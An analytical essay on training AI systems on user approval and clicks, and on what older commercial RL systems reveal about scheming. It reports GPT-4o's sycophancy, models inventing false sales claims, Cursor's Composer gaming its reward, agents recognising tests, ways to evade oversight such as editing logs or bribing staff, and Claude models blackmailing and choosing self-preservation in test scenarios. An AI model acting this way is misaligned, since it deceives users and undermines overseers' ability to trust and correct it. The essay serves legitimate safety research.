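Meta has trained a model on approval from real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, measured approval by the heart that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the team trained a second model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in the reward. In all three, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3.

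In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 per cent at the middle weight and 28 per cent at the highest, and the chatbot's tone became bubblier. When the team optimised too strongly for this reward, the model started ending conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. A recommender might also have learned that viewers like sentimental endings, but it could only have promoted videos that already had them, whereas the chatbot could write them itself.

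In Han and colleagues' results, the model's helpfulness and safety scores both fell as hearts were given more weight, although their introduction says it kept its helpfulness and safety. This was partly because people rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, so the predictor sometimes gave appropriate refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

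The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with user retention. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies to a new user that got a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. But a 28 per cent rise from one reply in a thousand is only about 0.03 percentage points. On that correlation alone, the odds of staying would rise by roughly 0.02 per cent, so the extra hearts are very weak evidence that people found the chatbot more useful.

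### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the ratings probably increased sycophancy,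 because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time, but its launch process didn't include a test for it. The company relied on the positive test results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

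The A/B test was a weak check on this change. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the company was judging the model partly by the same kind of rating it had just trained the model to earn. A guardrail metric helps only if it measures something the new reward could damage.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it tried to reduce the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

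The rollback was fast and successful, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier post about the episode. Restoring the old model couldn't undo the advice people had already received. A recommender can show someone a bad video, but unlike a chatbot, it can't tell them that their reckless plan is a good one.

*Position* (2026), a paper arguing that language models should serve users' well-being, treats the episode as a sign that sycophancy is a predictable result of training for short-term approval. OpenAI partly agreed at the time, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). But it had changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. The episode makes the drift towards agreement in the simulation by Williams and colleagues more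 credible, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o singled out vulnerable users.

OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and will let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results are good.

### Ads written to get clicks

Meta's advertising business has a more conventional metric, clicks on ads. Its Text Generation tool suggests variations on an advertiser's own text, which the advertiser can use, edit or ignore. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), describes AdLlama, a model they trained to suggest variations that get more clicks.

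Advertisers had long tested several texts with the same picture and the same target audience. The team turned these records into pairs, marked the text with the higher click rate as the winner, and trained a reward model to score winners above losers. It then trained AdLlama to write text y for an original ad x so as to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

where r is the reward model's score. KL measures how far AdLlama's choices of words have moved from those of the model it started as, which discourages drastic changes. The last term penalises long ads, because the model otherwise tended to write too much. The engineers choose β and α.

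The live test ran for ten weeks in early 2024 and randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to AdLlama or to a model trained to imitate well-written ads. The click rate was 6.7 per cent higher for advertisers with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent. The published standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 13 per cent for the increase, so the gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

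Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more variations, though no more ads. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions. But Meta's delivery system favours whichever variation performs best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving it more variations to choose from, even if the average text was no better.

AdLlama does not fully meet the conditions for a useful case set out at the start, because it learned from one batch of old ads and never from the results of its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the process with ads AdLlama wrote, so that it would learn from how they perform. They also acknowledge that clicks are a proxy for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

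The reward has no term for accuracy. The main results cover clicks, views and the number of ads, so they don't show whether AdLlama's ads were less truthful. The advertiser's approval is a safeguard against accidental errors, but a weaker one against exaggerations that increase sales, because the advertiser benefits from them too.

### Code that programmers accept

Cursor, which makes software for writing code, trains its models on users' responses much more often. Its Tab model suggests what a programmer might do next, and the programmer presses a key to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

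0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. Facebook's notification software faced a similar choice between sending and staying silent, but it didn't write the notifications.

Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained it with a method like YouTube's REINFORCE, but releasing new versions quickly removed most of the need for importance weights. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours, so the data came from a very recent version.

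The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but had fewer unwanted interruptions.

In March 2026 Cursor described similar training for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking each one against a set of tests. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The company gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals.

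Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. One arose because Cursor discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command, such as a malformed request to read a file. Training therefore penalized ordinary failures but not invalid commands, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The other loophole was to ask for clarification when an edit was risky, which Composer learned to do because it could lose reward for a bad edit but not for a question. Programmers sometimes want this, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too often, and the rate of editing would have kept falling. The team noticed the trend while monitoring the system and changed the reward. Facebook's software had only two actions, so it could not have avoided a penalty by asking a question or sending a broken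 command.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is a bigger risk with live training but harder to get away with, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. They have a point, since a simulated test has no users to complain, and Cursor also found unexpected gaming when it trained a later version, Composer 2.5, on artificial coding tasks. Cursor's research lead says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one. But users can object only to what they notice. Someone who accepts code with a hidden security flaw gives the same signal as someone who accepts good code, at least until the flaw causes trouble.

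### Competing for simulated customers

None of these companies published a direct test of whether training on approval or clicks made a model less truthful. El and Zou (2025) measured this with simulated audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o compared the messages with the source material to look for false claims.

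The 6.3 per cent increase in sales and the 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing in the widely quoted summary come from different training methods. The sales figure means that the trained model's pitch won 56.3 per cent of choices against the untrained model's, not that purchases increased. The table below uses the second method throughout.

| Task | Model | Choices won against the untrained model | Messages with false claims, before | After |
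|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims rose in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, a model changed the reported death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The older advertising systems could have promoted a misleading ad only if someone else had written it.

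Some of these results are much stronger than others. Each test used 1,024 items. On the sales task, Llama made about 23 false pitches before training and 27 after. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks the trained and untrained models had identical rates. The social media result for Qwen is much firmer, because false posts rose from roughly 17 to 49 with little variation between checks. Llama's posts became more accurate on the same task, which counts against any simple rule that competition makes models lie.

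Some of the harmful effects depended on the kind of audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined by age, income and similar facts instead of short biographies. The trained models still won more often, and misleading sales pitches still increased, by 18 per cent on average. But the rate of false claims in election messages didn't change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly rarer. Populist language increased with both audiences, though it is debatable whether populism should count as a fault in a campaign statement.

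A simulated customer also has little chance to discover that a watch case isn't silicone. Real buyers can read reviews, return the product and complain, and El and Zou accept that this might discourage false claims. They also tested one sales model on real people, who preferred its descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). This is close to the simulated result, so the gain in persuasion carried over to people. The comparison doesn't show whether false claims caused the gain, or whether anyone would have bought the product again.

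Some of the errors may also have a more innocent explanation. In both examples above, the untrained model left out the detail that the trained one got wrong. If audiences prefer specific messages, training will produce more specific claims, which gives the model more chances to get one wrong. The customer is misled either way, but checking the ad against the product description before it ran would catch this kind of error.

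## Why an uneventful record says little about capable agents

Companies trained software on clicks, fares, bids and energy use for more than a decade before chatbots became commercial products. No public account describes one of those systems behaving well under oversight so that it could pursue another goal later. A reader could reasonably find this reassuring, because if that kind of training tended to produce schemers, one might have turned up by now.

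Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize, make a similar argument about language models in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They are replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They argue that millions of people use AI systems every day, often in situations that never came up in training, and rarely if ever catch one plotting. In their view, believing that today's models only pretend to be friendly is like believing that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. Either could be true, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence.

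*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes how a good record could mislead people. Bostrom imagines years in which smarter cars crash less often and smarter military robots kill fewer bystanders. People conclude that "the smarter the AI, the safer it is", and they are right until a system becomes clever enough to see that good behaviour will get it released, which leads to what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

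His story shows that a good record can be falsely reassuring, but not how much weight the record deserves. That depends on what we would have seen if the worry were correct.

### What silence is worth

Suppose we want to know whether training on real-world rewards turns capable systems into schemers. The rule for updating on a clean record is

new odds = old odds × P(no scheming seen | training breeds schemers) / P(no scheming seen | it does not)

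The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A headline ranker can't scheme, regardless of what its training method would do to a more capable system, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. A thousand headline rankers don't change the odds either, because each one only multiplies them by 1.

The calculation changes for a system that could scheme. The table starts from a 25 per cent chance that training produces a schemer, Carlsmith's figure for a capable, goal-directed model.

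| Chance that we would notice scheming if training bred it | Likelihood ratio | Probability after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 25% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 23% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 14% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3% |

The top row includes both systems too simple to scheme and systems that scheme well enough to avoid detection. A clean record is most informative when it comes from systems that are capable of scheming but not of hiding it.

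Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), objects to how Bostrom reasons about very intelligent AI. Sceptical theists believe that seemingly pointless suffering may serve a purpose beyond human understanding. Danaher thinks Bostrom reasons the same way when he says that an AI which looks safe may have plans we can't detect. If good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety, testing an AI for safety is futile. Danaher argues that this either reduces Bostrom's position to absurdity or gives people another reason to share his fear.

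This is a fair warning to anyone who would dismiss all good behaviour by capable systems, but it doesn't apply to the headline ranker. We can discount the ranker's record without suspecting it of deception, because we know how it works.

Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, illustrates the limits of learning from simple systems in Cold Takes' *Appendices* (2022). She imagines aliens who learn that a human spaceship will land on their planet in ten years, and who experiment on mice to find out whether humans will conquer them. Cotra calls the comparison deliberately over-extreme, and she thinks researchers can learn more from experiments on small models than the aliens would learn from the mice. The comparison fits a program that adjusts advertising bids much better than it fits the language models of 2022, which she had in mind.

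In practice the likelihood ratio for the older systems is slightly below 1, because we might have misjudged what they could do. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that they could have schemed, and that we would have noticed any scheming half the time. Their clean record then lowers the probability from 25 per cent to 24.9 per cent.

Even a record from comparable systems would have to be long to show that scheming is rare. If a share p of capable systems scheme, and we are certain to notice when they do, the chance of seeing no scheming in twenty separately trained systems is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 14 per cent, so twenty clean cases rule out only higher rates at 95 per cent confidence. If we would notice only half the schemers, the limit rises to 28 per cent. Getting it below 1 per cent would take about 300 clean cases, even with perfect detection.

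Eight of the older deployments met all three conditions for a useful case, but they are not comparable to capable agents. The number of cases in the formula is therefore zero, which means it cannot rule out any rate. Eight comparable systems would have put an upper limit of 31 per cent on the rate.

### Carlsmith's conditions, checked against the cases

So far this assumes that the older systems could not scheme. Carlsmith sets out what scheming requires, which makes it possible to check.

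The argument starts with systems that use a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Few of the commercial systems worked this way. Google's controller for the server floor came closest because it planned ahead, but its plans covered only the air and water on one floor, and people had written its objective.

The next requirement is situational awareness, which Carlsmith expects a system to develop when such awareness helps with the task and the information is available. An assistant that reads email and browses the web has to know the date, who its user is and what it can do, and it can look up the company that trains it.

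The business systems had no use for such knowledge and no way to get it. Their inputs described readers, budgets and temperatures, but not engineers, training runs or the systems themselves. Engineers retrained the cooling software every day, but its inputs contained no information about the retraining.

A schemer also needs a goal that reaches beyond the training episode. Carlsmith defines the episode as the period over which training actively pushes a system to get results. If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the episode can't exceed six months, because no update could respond to anything that happened later. Within that limit, the episode can be longer than the engineers intended. In his example, 1,000 agents each play 100 games of StarCraft, a strategy video game, and the trainer keeps the agent that does best in the last game. This favours agents that sacrifice early games to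 win the last one, even if each game officially counts as its own episode.

Engineers' choices between versions of a recommender could have a similar effect, so the published horizons may understate what the whole process favoured.

An agent trained on long episodes may still have no goal that extends beyond them. In another of Carlsmith's examples, training rewards an agent for gold coins collected within ten minutes. The agent's learned goal might be to get coins in those ten minutes or to get coins over all time, and either goal could earn the same reward. The simulated sellers that learned to collude could not differ in this way, because each was only a table of estimated profits. YouTube's network is harder to inspect, but its published design only matched viewers with videos.

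The last requirement is that the system performs well in training in order to gain power later. In the usual account, good performance also protects the schemer's goal, because training is less likely to change a system that scores well. Carlsmith doubts that this would work reliably, since training keeps adjusting a system however well it performs.

Some of the simpler systems gained more control when they performed well. The operator of the Chinese data center let the learned policy control more cooling units as its tests went well. But the policy had learned from old logs of temperatures and valve positions, in which no operator ever rewarded good behaviour with more control, so it could not have behaved well in order to get more units.

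Even with such a motive, these systems had few ways to act on it. Cotra lists ways a capable agent might do so, such as editing the record of its actions before people review it, changing the software in which they enter their scores, or bribing an employee. A policy whose only outputs are water temperatures and flow rates can do none of these.

To conceal something, an agent also needs some understanding of what its overseers can see. The cooling software came close to a hidden violation when it compensated for a faulty sensor, but any engineer could read the unusual setting in the log. Alibaba's bidder, trained with a badly designed reward, spent its whole budget, and the spending was visible in the accounts. Neither program had any information about which of its actions people checked.

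### Safeguards that assume nobody is anticipating them

A staged launch works if a system misbehaves as often during the test as afterwards. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in every 1,000 tasks and reviewers notice every case. A test of 5,000 tasks then has a 99 per cent chance of catching the harmful behaviour. If the agent recognises 95 per cent of the test tasks as tests and behaves well on those, the chance falls to 22 per cent, but the agent will still cause about 1,000 harmful incidents in its first million real tasks.

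Apprentice mode in Microsoft's Personalizer has the same weakness. Personalizer could take over from a customer's existing software once it matched that software often enough. A high match rate showed that a bandit had learned to imitate. An agent that wanted control would also match the old software, so customers couldn't use the match rate to tell the two apart.

Other checks relied on accurate information from the system being checked. Estimates from logs need the true probability of each choice, and at Microsoft the service that made the choice also supplied the probability. Google's cooling software ruled out actions when its networks' confidence was low. Training did not reward those networks for appearing confident, but an agent that must state its own confidence has a reason to exaggerate it if low-confidence plans get rejected.

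The effectiveness of hard limits depends much less on whether the system tries to get around them. The cooling plant's local controls rejected forbidden settings regardless of why the system chose them, and a separate controller limited how many notifications Facebook sent. Limits like these can constrain a capable agent too, as long as it can't access the systems that enforce them. A human override also requires someone to notice the problem in time.

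Developers can also stage opportunities to cheat and penalise an AI for taking them. Cotra expects this to help somewhat, because an AI that can't tell traps from real opportunities may pass up both. But she thinks simple interventions like this would change the AI's strategy for earning reward without changing its motive. The older systems had no separate motive behind their strategies. When Alibaba's researchers changed the reward that had made their bidder overspend, nothing else in the system would have kept it overspending.

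### Continuity, and the case against expecting schemers

A reasonable objection to discounting the older record so heavily is that AI changed gradually and some of the older methods are still in use. Cursor, for example, trains its Tab model on programmers' responses with a method like the one YouTube used. If that method produced hidden aims, traces of them might have appeared in simpler networks first.

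Barnett and colleagues make a related argument about future AI systems. They see a long continuum between agents with no power and agents that could take over the world, and they place Microsoft in the middle, since nobody could easily shut it down but it couldn't conquer humanity. They argue that AI systems will pass through this middle range, which gives people time to notice and fix problems. They say that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company deployed them, observed faults and patched them.

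They are right that the middle range matters, since we would learn the most from good behaviour by systems there. But the recommenders were at the bottom of the continuum, where scheming can't occur. Patching also fixes only the faults that people find, so if some models hide their faults well, repeated patching could remove the visible faults and leave the hidden ones in place.

A different kind of reassurance comes from how neural networks learn. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) disputes a common argument for expecting schemers, which are systems that perform well in training so that they can seek power later. According to this argument, almost any long-term goal could motivate a system to scheme, whereas few goals would make it perform well honestly. Possible schemers therefore outnumber possible honest systems, so training seems more likely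 to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. Their example is four-digit addition, which has 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and researchers trained a network on 992 of them. Nearly every rule that fits those 992 sums gives wrong answers on the rest, yet trained networks do well on new sums. Bad networks exist, often close to the good ones, but researchers found them only by deliberately rewarding failure on new data. So we can't tell from the number of possible outcomes which one training will favour.

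They also argue that networks tend to learn rules whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when it spots a chance to escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less, compared with Carlsmith's estimate of 25 per cent.

Belrose and Pope's comparison with arithmetic works well against crude counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, an essay from May 2026, describes such arguments as holding only when there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome, and success on new data is such a reason. But one commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that while training favours simple rules, which explains why networks learn to add, it need not favour harmless goals. A capable system with almost any goal could see that giving the right answers in training would serve that goal.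 The same commenter accepts that counting arguments carry negligible weight for systems that couldn't scheme.

The claim about abrupt changes in behaviour also looks too strong. Ordinary training can produce behaviour that depends on subtle cues, as it did in the chatbot that learned to single out vulnerable simulated users. But training rewarded the chatbot's behaviour directly, and it never rewards a schemer's eventual betrayal.

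Wheaton gives another reason to think scheming is unlikely in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. Training changes a model in small steps. If the model's goals became slightly longer-term, but not long-term enough to motivate scheming, they would distract it from the immediate reward and it would score worse. Training should therefore make its goals shorter-term again before scheming could begin.

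Carlsmith takes the problem of small steps seriously, but he also describes another route, through business metrics. Companies have an incentive to build AI that pursues instructions such as "make lots of money for my company over the next year". They might also reward an action today because it looks profitable in the long run. A model trained this way could come to care about profits earned long after its last update. Google's ad auction used predictions of long-term effects in a similar way, and it avoided this problem only because nothing in it could adopt a goal.

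*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* goes further than Carlsmith. It argues that powerful reinforcement learners trained under one recent proposal would cooperate with people only while cooperating served the learners' own interests.

Cotra describes evidence that would move her towards the optimists. Researchers would show that a model can recognise red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict in advance that it would approach purple ones instead. Many such successes in different domains would show that people understand when training fails to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward. In her view, anyone who expects a powerful model not to aim for reward is claiming to have that understanding.

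None of these estimates depends on the record of the older commercial systems. The reasons to accept Belrose and Pope's 0.1 per cent concern how networks learn, and they would be the same if YouTube had never used reinforcement learning.

### The opposite mistake

Treating the older systems as early schemers would be just as wrong. The simulated sellers punished price cuts, and the simulated recommender polarised its users to get more clicks later. Both behaviours would have occurred whether or not capable agents turn out to scheme, so the likelihood ratio is again close to 1.

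The pricing algorithms had no goal other than profit, and they would have responded to a price cut staged by a regulator exactly as they responded to one in the market. Repeated updates to a table of numbers produced behaviour that looked strategic. This is a reason for caution when a language model appears to plan something, because its behaviour alone may not show whether it did.

AI systems can cause serious harm without scheming. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) finds no good argument that language models will become an existential threat without anyone setting them a large-scale task. But it still lists two worries: competitive pressure to automate economic decisions, and opaque systems that concentrate wealth and power. The higher fuel margins in Germany are better evidence for worries of this kind than for scheming.

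### What does carry over

Some of the older failures didn't depend on the learner being simple, and these are the ones to expect again. One is pursuing a flawed proxy. Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and earning money, so the goal appears to work. Later it finds that it could make the sponsor happy by implanting electrodes in their brain. The proxy was wrong from the start, and the AI's record was good because its options were limited.

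Cursor's coding agent followed the same pattern on a much smaller scale when it issued invalid commands to avoid a penalty. But a capable agent may also understand its operators' wishes much better than a recommender could. That should help if training rewards the agent for acting on those wishes.

Incomplete constraints may do more damage with capable agents than with earlier systems. The cooling software could use only the settings its engineers had given it, so leaving one out restricted it further. An agent with a web browser and a command line starts with everything those tools can do, and if its designers constrain it with a list of prohibitions, it can still do anything they forget to list.

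Feedback loops and the danger of learning from faulty logs also carry over to capable agents. At MSN, engineers' mistakes caused the faults. But if people reward an agent based on progress reports it writes itself, training will favour any change that makes the reports look better.

### Systems that meet some of the conditions

Language models have come closer to meeting some of the missing conditions. Carlsmith argued in 2023 that when a model says it is GPT-4, made by OpenAI, and uses that fact coherently, we should assume by default that it has something like real understanding. He thought coding might not clearly require situational awareness, but Cursor's research lead has since said that its coding model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one. That ability is only a small part of situational awareness, and the evidence for it here is one person's remark about his own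 product. But it is the part that matters most for testing, because a clean result is weaker evidence if the model may have recognised the test.

Barnett and colleagues reproduce further examples from Yudkowsky and Soares. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail and left messages for itself, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic built, several models chose to kill a person to preserve themselves.

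Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is rare and typical of humans, so it doesn't support the book's claim that AI systems have alien drives. Whether a motive is alien matters little for scheming, because people also deceive others to keep their positions. The rarity matters more, because an invented scenario can show that a model is able to act against its overseers, but not how often training makes a model inclined to do so.

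*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is a report for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of another company over several days.

An incident like this is not necessarily scheming. As Carlsmith notes, a model that pursues only the reward for its current task may also deceive people, or even try to escape, to get it. To tell the two apart, investigators need to find out what goal the agents were pursuing and how they acquired it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask whether agents took active steps to deceive people, and whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.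 METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.
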